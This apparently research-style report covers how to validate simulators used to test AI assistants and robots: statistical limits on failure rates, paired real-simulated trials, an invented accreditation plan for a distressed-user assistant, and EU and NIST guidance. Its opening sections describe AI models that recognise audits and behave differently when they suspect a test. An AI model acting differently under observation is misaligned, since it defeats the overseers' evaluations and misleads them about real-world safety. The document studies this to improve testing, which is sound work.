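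To close the gap, testers can make tests look more like real use, which brings $r$ closer to $q$, or developers can train the model to behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, which brings $h_T$ closer to $h_R$. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow the model to say that it suspects a test, but ask it to act as if the consequences may be real. Testers can check whether the model's behaviour stays the same by adding and removing signs of a test, as peralice did. cheema argues that Anthropic should report the effect of awareness on behaviour for each new model.

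### What realism filters can do

Most effort so far has gone into realism. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes to the auditing tool. The first is a *realism classifier*, a language model that checks each message or tool result the auditor writes. If it classifies the text as implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it before the system under test receives it. The second is a manual revision of the scenario descriptions, in which Anthropic's researchers added varied names, places and background detail, and moved opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation.

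They tested both changes on ten models. On Claude models, the median fall in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the new descriptions and 47.3% with both. These are relative falls, so a model that had recognised 90% of audits would still recognise about 47% of them with both changes. If the tests were independent, ten passes would then multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 21 instead of 1.7.

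However, the researchers had measured only the awareness that models put into words, and had adjusted the scenarios to reduce only that. They expected unstated recognition to fall too but had no concrete evidence of how much. If it did not fall, the factor would still be 1.7.

Some signs of a test also can't be filtered out without removing the test itself. Anthropic separates signs that come from the environment, such as inconsistent tool results, from those that come from the task. An audit may have to give a model unusual authority or contradictory goals to see what it does with them.

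Making a trap less obvious can also weaken the test by causing the model to miss the trap. Several models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative after the changes. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, because it now appeared later and among routine material. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models were safer. To avoid this, testers should calculate the rate of misbehaviour only from runs in which the model noticed the opportunity.

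For most models, rates of misbehaviour were broadly similar in the original and improved tests. Cheating rates also changed little when Kissane and colleagues made their audits more realistic. Either recognising a test had little effect on how these models behaved, or they still recognised too many of the improved tests for a difference to show.

The latest version, Petri 3.0, can use a product's real instructions and surrounding software, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*. The auditor therefore has less to invent. But OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial, so a filter's measured benefit applies only to the models it was tested on.

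## How strong a claim can simulated runs support?

If a system passes a thousand simulated runs, testers can put an upper bound on how often it fails in that simulator. They also need real trials to turn this into a bound on real failures, and the number of real trials usually determines how strong the claim can be.

### The rule of three

If a system fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is given by:

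$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, testers who see $n$ runs without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for interpreting reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon with no complications in 50 operations can rule out a complication rate above 6% at that confidence level, but not a rate of 5%.

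A million clean runs give a limit of 3 in a million, which may still be too high for a widely used product. Suppose that a system fails once in 10 million uses. The chance that a million runs include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

so the test would probably miss it. With a million uses a day, the failure would then happen about every ten days. Testers would need about 30 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

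The rule assumes independent runs. Anthropic's 3,200 audit sessions came from running about 1,600 scenarios twice each. If both runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, only 1,600 sessions would count as independent, and zero failures would give an upper limit of 0.19% instead of 0.09%.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when the developer chose that version from several. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions in 300 runs each, and each version really fails 1% of the time. Any one version has a 5% chance of a clean record, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will have a clean record. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) shows that testers have to correct for such a choice. A simple correction divides the 5% risk of error by 20, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1%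 to 2%.

Vincent and colleagues derive limits on a robot's failure rate from simulated runs alone, but only by assuming that the simulator exactly represents the real robot and its surroundings. They also give wider limits for an imperfect simulator, and these require the developer to specify how large the mismatch could be.

The limit $3/n$ is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the clean record with whatever else the analyst knows, and warns that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire in later calculations. If ten earlier versions each failed about once in 10,000 uses, 3% is a poor estimate of a new version's failure rate after 100 clean runs. But the earlier record is useful only if the new version resembles the old ones.

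### The limit set by validation

Paired trials can replace the assumption of a perfect simulator with a measurement. When a system fails in a real case, a simulation of the same case either fails too or passes. Cases that fail in both cannot be more common than simulated failures as a whole, so:

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure and simulated pass})$$

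Suppose that testers make a million simulated runs and 300 paired trials, all drawn at random from the cases expected in use:

| Evidence | Limit from the rule of three |
|---|---|
| No failures in 1,000,000 simulated runs | 0.0003% |
| No real failure with a simulated pass in 300 paired trials | 1% |
| Real failure rate, from adding the two | about 1% |

Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) adds its error probabilities in the same way. The sum is also more cautious than it looks, because combining such limits compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Testers can raise the joint confidence to 95%, with the total still about 1%, by allowing a 4.9% error for the paired trials and only 0.1% for the plentiful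 simulated runs.

A billion simulated runs would not noticeably improve this result. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 paired trials.

In this example, the simulation adds nothing. If the 300 real trials had no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate from those trials alone, at 95% confidence. If a simulator never shows a failure, the absence of disagreement in the paired trials means only that the real trials had no failures either.

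Simulation helps when the system fails in the same cases in simulation as in reality. Suppose the system fails in 12 of the 300 real trials, it also fails in the simulated versions of those 12, and its failure rate over a million simulated runs is 4%. The real trials alone give an upper limit of about 6.4% on the real failure rate. Adding the 1% limit on disagreement to the simulated 4% gives an upper limit of about 5%.

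The paired trials can also detect a system that behaves well only because it recognises the simulation, since it would pass the simulated run and fail the real one. This works only if the system doesn't also identify the real trials as tests.

Testers can use measurements in the same way as passes and failures. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes a method in which they sample $N$ cases and record the largest gap between simulation and reality. With confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, a new case from the same source has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of exceeding that gap. With 300 cases and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the confidence is 95%. If the largest gap in 300 braking trials is 3 metres, and the simulated car always stops with more than 3 metres to spare, the real car should fail to stop in time in at most 1% of such cases.

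### Using simulation to sharpen a real estimate

Simulation can contribute more to estimating an average than to ruling out rare failures. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds in 80% of 100 real chats. Testers simulate the same 100 requests and get 90%. They then simulate 10,000 other requests from the airline's real traffic and get 86%. The first 100 requests were apparently easier than usual, so the 80% is probably a little too high.

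Statisticians call a cheap measurement used in this way a *control variate*. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{F} - \beta\,(\bar{G}_{paired} - \bar{G}_{extra})$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the average real result and the two $\bar{G}$ terms are the simulated averages for the paired and the extra requests. The factor $\beta$ is how far the real result tends to move when the simulated one moves by one point. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the estimate is $80 - 0.5 \times (90 - 86) = 78\%$. The simulator's optimism does not bias the estimate, because a constant error cancels out when testers subtract one simulated average from the other.

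Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of this estimate, which measures how much it would vary if testers repeated the whole exercise:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F)$$

There are $n$ paired trials and $k$ extra simulated runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results on the same cases. When simulated runs are plentiful, $k/(k+n)$ is close to 1 and the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ of its former size. This has the same effect as multiplying the number of real trials by $1/(1-\rho^2)$:

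| Correlation | Variance that remains | Equivalent increase in real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.01 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 times |

The high correlations in earlier sections do not belong in this table because they were calculated from average rates for several robot policies or kinds of misbehaviour. The control variate requires simulated and real results to agree case by case, and a simulator may rank eight policies perfectly without predicting which individual attempts will fail.

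### Measured savings in cars and robots

Luo and colleagues tested the method on 138 real drives through intersections. They replayed each drive in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, and made 781 extra simulated runs. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives for an equally precise estimate. With unlimited simulated runs and the same correlation, the estimate would have been as precise as one from about 100 times as many real drives as they had, so the number of simulated runs limited the gain in precision.

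The correlation was so high partly because the simulator rebuilt the same drives it was predicting. In a test of how well a four-legged robot follows speed commands, the correlation over 200 paired trials was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate hardly changed. The researchers then used 50 of the trials to train a program that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but they could not use those 50 trials again in the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

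*Prediction-powered inference* is a closely related method. Testers start from the average of many simulated results and add the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials:

$$\hat{\mu}_{PPI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Here $f$ is a simulated result and $Y$ a real one. For the airline, the estimate is $86 + (80 - 90) = 76\%$, the same as a control variate with $\beta = 1$. This version helps only if the differences $Y - f$ vary less than the real results. If real and simulated results are equally variable, that requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

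Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and other objects. They compared three situations, each with 60 paired trials:

| What they tested | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| A policy trained to pick up a tomato, tried on other objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
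| A general-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| The same general-purpose policy, three of those positions | about −0.05 | none |

Dropping a single starting position removed the benefit. That position was harder than the others in both reality and simulation, and without it the simulator could not predict the remaining variation. Testers therefore have to remeasure the correlation whenever they change the range of cases.

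Badithela and colleagues also raised the number of simulated runs to 50,000, but the interval around the estimate stopped narrowing at a width set by the 60 paired differences.

They also warn that the intervals in Sim2Val may be too narrow when there are few paired trials, because testers have to estimate the variance from those same trials. In their experiments, such intervals seemed to miss the true value more often as the number of simulated runs grew.

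Exact pairs are often hard to obtain. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to predict real results from simulations, older versions of the system and tests in other places, then corrects its predictions with real trials. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, equivalent to running about 1.6 times as many real trials. The training data can come from anywhere, but the trials used for the correction must be run under the conditions of actual use.

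None of these methods helps much with measuring rare failures. If the paired trials include no failures, testers cannot calculate a correlation between real and simulated failures. Luo and colleagues note that their work covers average performance and that measuring rare, extreme results is a separate and critical part of validation.

### Letting simulators place the bets

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a way to use simulators of unknown quality. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a robot succeeds 50% of the time. Simulators determine the size of each bet, and real trials determine whether it wins. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler reaches $20, testers reject the claim. They repeat the test for every possible success rate,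 and the rates they have not rejected form a confidence interval for the robot's true success rate.

If the simulators predict 75% success, the method's formula gives a moderate bet that multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 after each real success, so eight successes in a row take the gambler past $20. If they predict 95%, the formula gives a larger bet that multiplies the money by 1.9, so five in a row are enough. But a single failure with the larger bet would leave the gambler with only a tenth of the money.

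A bad simulator leaves the interval wide but does not make it wrong more often than it should be. Testers can also check the results after every trial and stop whenever they like. In experiments with artificial data and real robots, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. These figures average over all nine methods, so the gain over the best of them is smaller.

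The same caution applies to simulated people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that social scientists who want to confirm a hypothesis should correct simulated answers with real ones, not just show that the two look alike. In one case they cite, a language model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but the estimates based on its labels were off by roughly 30%, and their 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Small errors can add up to a large bias if they mostly affect one group of people.

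### Correcting the mix of cases

Simulated cases often come in the wrong proportions. If testers know the real proportions, they can give each simulated run a weight equal to the real share of its kind divided by the simulated share:

$$w_k = \frac{\text{real share of kind } k}{\text{simulated share of kind } k}$$

Take agent A from the first section, which failed on 1% of clear requests and 20% of confused ones. In 1,000 simulated runs:

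| Kind of request | Simulated share | Real share | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 9 | 6 |
| Confused | 10% | 40% | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 29 | 86 |

Reweighting raises the simulated failure rate from 2.9% to 8.6%, the correct figure for the real mix. The new estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on only 100 confused requests. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 weighted runs give about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones. Reweighting corrects only the mix. If the simulated customers are confused differently from real ones, the 20% failure rate on confused requests and the reweighted result will both be wrong.

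The method does not work for situations that the simulator never produces. Suppose that 2% of real customers switch between two languages in one message and no simulated customer does. The weight would be 2% divided by zero, and more runs would not help. Statisticians call this *missing support*. Testers can still calculate a limit by assuming that the agent fails all of these customers, which gives $0.98 \times 8.6\% + 2\% = 10.4\%$.

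Testers need to know what share of real cases the simulation leaves out. If they read 300 randomly chosen real chats and every one fits a simulated kind, then by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that the missing share is below 1%. But this works only if they notice an unfamiliar kind of chat when they see one.

Simulations are particularly at risk of leaving out some of what real people do when language models play the people. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' answers varied less than people's. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were also too alike.

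### Claims beyond the paired data

Engineers can sometimes justify a claim about conditions for which they have no paired trials. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) describes models that combine a highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable parts based on approximations or data. Engineers can use the theory to extrapolate, provided they account for the uncertainty in the less reliable parts.

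A car's brakes are a simple example. At a constant deceleration $a$, a car travelling at speed $v$ stops in

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that decelerates at 7.5 metres per second squared stops in about 13 metres from 50 km/h and 51 metres from 100 km/h. The relation between speed and distance is reliable, but the deceleration may drop at higher speeds because the brakes get hotter. If tests of the brakes alone show that the deceleration never drops below 6 metres per second squared, engineers can claim a stopping distance of at most about 64 metres from 100 km/h, not counting reaction time, without having tested the car at that speed.

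Software can sometimes provide an equally firm limit. If the airline's payment system rejects every refund above $200, the agent cannot pay a larger one, whatever a customer says. Testers need to verify the payment system's code, but they don't need to know how customers behave.

Such a limit is much harder to find for human behaviour. No known law determines how a distressed passenger will respond to a question, and matching people on one topic may be weak evidence of matching them on another. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which language models reproduced 77% of the main effects found in human experiments, but only 42% in experiments on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

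Testers cannot safely assume even the direction of a simulator's error. On the hardest tasks in *Lost in Simulation*, the agent did better with people than with simulated customers, even though simulated customers are generally more cooperative.

Assuming the worst about people the tests don't cover usually gives a limit too high to be useful. If 30% of the airline's customers telephone and testers have data only on typed chats, the worst case is that the agent fails every caller, which puts the upper limit on its overall failure rate above 30%. To make a stronger claim about callers, the airline would have to run trials with real telephone calls. If the agent handled 300 randomly chosen calls without failing, the airline could put the upper limit on the failure rate for callers at about 1%.

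## What would accrediting an AI test simulator require, and do current rules ask for it?

An upper limit on failures is useful to the people deciding on a release only if they can see which assumptions it depends on. A safety case states those assumptions, which usually include the validity of the simulator.

### The simulator's place in a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false. Evidence is material such as test or simulation results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

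Take a chat assistant that some people will use while they are in distress. A very short safety case might read:

- **Claim:** The assistant responds badly to signs of danger in at most 5% of conversations with distressed adults.
- **Evidence:** It responded badly in 1% of 10,000 simulated conversations.
- **Argument:** The simulated rate is close to the real one.

The argument depends on the simulator being valid, and the 10,000 runs cannot show this because they involved no real people. The developer should therefore state the simulator's validity as a second claim, such as "the simulator understates the real failure rate by at most 3 percentage points", and support it by comparing simulated conversations with real ones. The developer also needs evidence that the scorer is accurate and that the assistant behaves the same way when it suspects a test.

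The claim also has to be specific enough to check. According to *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), evaluators should first decide whether a claim concerns a criterion or a construct. The rate of bad responses is a criterion, so testers can check it against real conversations. Compassion is a construct, an abstract quality, so testers who claim that an assistant is compassionate would also have to show that their score measures compassion.

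Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that safety cases for AI often leave out such details. Many compared a system with a baseline but did not give a numerical threshold or show that the baseline was safe. Many also did not specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release. An accreditation plan would settle these points for the simulator before testing begins.

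### An illustrative accreditation plan

The following plan and its numbers are invented for illustration. A developer wants to replace the current version of its chat assistant. The developer has a simulator in which a language model plays adults in distress, including some with suicidal thoughts. A conversation counts as a failure if clinicians judge that the assistant missed a sign of danger, made the danger worse or did not direct the person to suitable help.

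| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The simulator will estimate the new version's failure rate, to support a decision on releasing it to the product's existing adult users. |
| Referent | The developer supplies 2,000 real conversations between distressed adults and the current version, with the users' consent. It builds the simulator with 1,000 of them, and an outside panel keeps the other 1,000 sealed. |
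| Domain of validation | The accreditation covers typed English, one country and single conversations of up to 40 messages. It does not cover children, voice calls or relationships that develop over weeks. |
| Criterion for the simulator | The 95% interval for its error must show that it understates the failure rate by less than 3 points. |
| Criterion for the scorer | The judge model must flag every one of at least 60 conversations that clinicians have called failures. By the rule of three, it then probably misses fewer than 5%. |
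| Requirement for release | The new version's real failure rate must be below 5%, after allowing for the simulator's error. |

The referent is the hardest part to get right. If the developer uses an automatic filter to find distressed users, the filter will miss people who describe their situation indirectly, so clinicians also have to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. The referent will still leave out people who refuse consent or delete their conversations. Since outside readers in the shopping study were poor judges of how shoppers felt, the developer should also ask some volunteers how they felt during their conversations.

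### Paired trials without new risk

Testers cannot ethically send people in crisis to an untested assistant. The sealed conversations avoid this problem because they have already taken place. For each one, the panel gives the simulator a description of the person's situation, has it talk with the current version of the assistant, and compares the outcome with the outcome of the real conversation.

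These pairs show how accurate the simulator is with the current version, but people may react differently to the new one. Some further checks are possible without exposing anyone in crisis to it:

- If the developer has records from an older version, the panel can test whether the simulator reproduces the real difference between the older version and the current one.
- Volunteers who are well can act out invented situations with the new version while a clinician watches and can stop the conversation. An ethics committee would have to approve this. The simulator then plays the same situations.
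- The new version can draft replies to real messages while the users see only the current version's replies. This tests one reply at a time, as OpenAI's replays do.

Suppose that the sealed conversations give these results:

| | Simulated failure | Simulated pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Real pass | 15 | 925 | 940 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

The assistant failed in 6% of real conversations and 4.5% of simulated ones, so the simulator understates the rate by 1.5 points. The uncertainty depends on the pairs that disagree. If $b$ is the number of real failures with a simulated pass, $c$ is the number of simulated failures with a real pass, and $n$ is the number of pairs, the standard error is:

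$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{30 + 15 - 225/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.67 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the simulator meets the 3-point criterion.

The new version then fails in 100 of 10,000 simulated conversations. The upper end of the 95% interval for that rate is 1.2%. Adding the simulator's possible error of 2.8 points gives a limit of about 4%, which is below the required 5%. Each of the two upper limits has about a 2.5% chance of being too low, so their sum holds with at least 95% confidence. The 4% limit also assumes that the simulator is no more optimistic about the new version than it was about the current one. The further checks can cast doubt on this assumption but cannot prove it.

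The result is less precise for smaller groups. If only 100 of the sealed conversations came from people over 55, and the proportions were the same, the interval for the simulator's error would run from −2.6 to 5.6 points. The panel would need about 765 conversations from people over 55 to meet the 3-point criterion. With fewer, it should report that it has no reliable estimate for that age group.

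Meeting the criteria does not make the failure rate acceptable. With 10,000 distressed conversations a day, a 4% rate would mean 400 failures. The plan also sets no limit on deaths or injuries, which are too rare to measure in 1,000 conversations and may never appear in a transcript.

### Who decides, and when the accreditation ends

In this example a health regulator appoints the panel, which includes clinicians, a statistician and someone who has lived through a mental health crisis. The panel sets the criteria before anyone opens the sealed conversations. It then decides whether the simulator is acceptable, while the developer remains responsible for the release. This follows the military practice of not letting the people who built a simulator decide whether it is acceptable.

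The panel's funding also matters because, as Dave and colleagues point out, evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them. They also mention a proposal by third-party evaluators for minimum conditions on access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. In the example, the developer pays the regulator a fixed fee whether or not the panel accepts the simulator.

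The accreditation report lists the events that end or suspend the accreditation:

| Event | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| The developer wants to test another version of the assistant. | The panel repeats the checks with volunteers and draft replies. |
| The assistant gains new tools, a voice or a memory of earlier conversations. | The developer collects real data on the new feature. |
| The language model that plays the users changes. | The panel repeats the paired comparison. If the team has adjusted the simulator in response to earlier results, it needs new sealed conversations. |
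| The product enters another country, or the share of users under 25 changes by more than 10 points. | The panel compares the simulator with the new users. |
| Clinicians find more than 52 failures in 1,000 random conversations after the release. | The panel suspends the accreditation, because so many failures would be unlikely if the true rate were 4%. |
| Twelve months pass. | The developer applies again. |

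### What current guidance asks for

The European Union, the US standards agency NIST and an international network of government bodies have all published guidance on evaluating AI. **None of this guidance requires anyone to accredit a simulator.**

Among current rules, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to asking for simulator accreditation. It is voluntary and helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may indicate the standards the rest of the world will come to expect.

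Developers that sign the Code commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test. Developers might show this with large enough samples, repeated runs and close reading of transcripts. External validity means the evaluations are "suitably calibrated", so that their results indicate how the model behaves in other settings.

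The word "calibrated" suggests a comparison with reality, but the Code's examples are less demanding: documenting the test environment, its diversity, and how it differs from the real context. Under this wording, the developer in the illustration might show external validity by writing that its simulated users are more patient than real people, without measuring how much that difference changes the failure rate.

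Other provisions match parts of the accreditation plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the same text, lists simulations among acceptable evaluation methods. Developers deciding whether a risk is acceptable must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer that took this seriously would compare its earlier forecasts with what happened. Developers must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold, which resembles the list of events that end an accreditation.

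The Code also generally requires evaluations by independent outsiders. Developers can skip them if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The outsiders evaluate the model, but nobody has to decide separately whether the simulator is good enough.

The Code might not apply to the distressed-user assistant. Its safety chapter covers advanced models rather than the products built on them, so a company that builds a counselling service on another developer's model falls outside it. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions public mental health only as an example for developers to consider when they look for further risks.

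NIST's guidance is also voluntary, and two of its three relevant documents are drafts:

- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft AI 800-2 in January 2026. It covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks, and NIST describes its practices as preliminary.
- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced draft AI 200-2, a four-stage method with which organisations design tests for their own purposes. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.
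- In AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that often measure the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques, and illustrates them with 22 language models. A more precise score can still be far from the rate in real use, however.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's first draft. The network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance recommends making tests reflect real use as far as is practical and checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The scoring check amounts to validating one part of a simulated test. But the guidance does not cover red-teaming, tests of agents or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The distressed-user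 test is of this last kind.

Developers' system cards contain some of what an accreditation report would include, such as Anthropic's caution about its audit scores for Opus 5 and OpenAI's about its replay forecasts for GPT-5.5. These warnings help readers, but the developers themselves chose what to measure and how much error to tolerate.

### Can accreditation keep up?

The most practical objection to accreditation is that it is slow. The F-35's simulator trials finished three years late, while AI developers may release several models in a year. Lee and colleagues add that many products depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

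Accrediting the simulator rather than the assistant reduces this problem, because much of the work carries over to the next version. In the illustration, reading 1,000 conversations at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or 25 hours for each of ten clinicians. The EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so the reading could fit within a normal testing period. Collecting the conversations and getting consent would take longer, but a developer could do both continuously. A company that relies on another developer's model could insist on a fixed version or advance notice of changes.

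Every release would still need some checks. If there is no time for them, the developer can use the simulator anyway, but should not describe it as accredited for that release.

### Who can see the real conversations?

Developers hold the best data on real use, and users have good reasons to want it kept private. Public collections such as WildChat are a poor substitute because few of their conversations are likely to involve a crisis. Outsiders therefore often cannot check a simulator against real use.

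The EU Code only partly addresses this. Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. An official could use these to see what the simulated conversations look like, but not whether real ones are similar. External evaluators get access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, but the Code does not list users' conversations among what they should receive.

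A panel could inspect the conversations on the developer's computers and publish only the totals, as in the table of paired results. Readers would have to trust the panel, but they would no longer depend entirely on the developer's word. This would not help a new company with no users, which could run trials with volunteers but could not yet justify a failure rate for people in real distress.

### Accreditation for a smaller claim

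No settled theory predicts how a frightened person will answer an assistant. Dave and colleagues also cite the argument that language models' opaque structure, cultural biases and random outputs make such simulations harder to validate. These problems are a strong objection to accrediting a simulator for people or situations outside its referent data. The objection is weaker within the domain of validation, where testers can measure the simulator's error without having to explain it.

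A panel could also accredit the simulator for the more limited purpose of finding faults. It might ask clinicians to review 100 simulated failures and require that at least 80 could plausibly happen to a real person. This review needs no paired trials, and each confirmed failure gives the developer something to fix. The panel would state in the accreditation that finding no failures is not evidence of safety.

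A simulator can rank versions correctly even if it gets the rates wrong, but checking its ranking requires real data. If the developer has real records for five earlier versions, the panel could require the simulator to put them in the right order, which would happen by chance only one time in 120. The developer could then use the simulator to choose between two similar candidates, though both might still be too dangerous to release.

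### False confidence

The word "accredited" might persuade the public that an assistant is safe, even if the panel has only approved a simulator for comparing two versions of it. Oreskes and colleagues worried about the word "validated" for the same reason. The panel can reduce this danger by replacing the general label with a specific statement, such as: "For typed English conversations with adults, this simulator understated the current version's failure rate by 0.2 to 2.8 points. The accreditation does not cover voice calls or children and does not certify the assistant." Advertisers may still shorten the statement, so the panel would need the power to withdraw its approval.

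Accrediting a simulator also gives developers a reason to optimize for it. If a developer trains its assistant on the simulated conversations, its scores may improve more than its performance with real people. Keeping part of the test secret should help, but perhaps not always. In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, benchmarks with secret questions brought scores closer to user satisfaction in most cases but widened the gap in a few. The panel would therefore still have to compare the scores with real conversations after each release.
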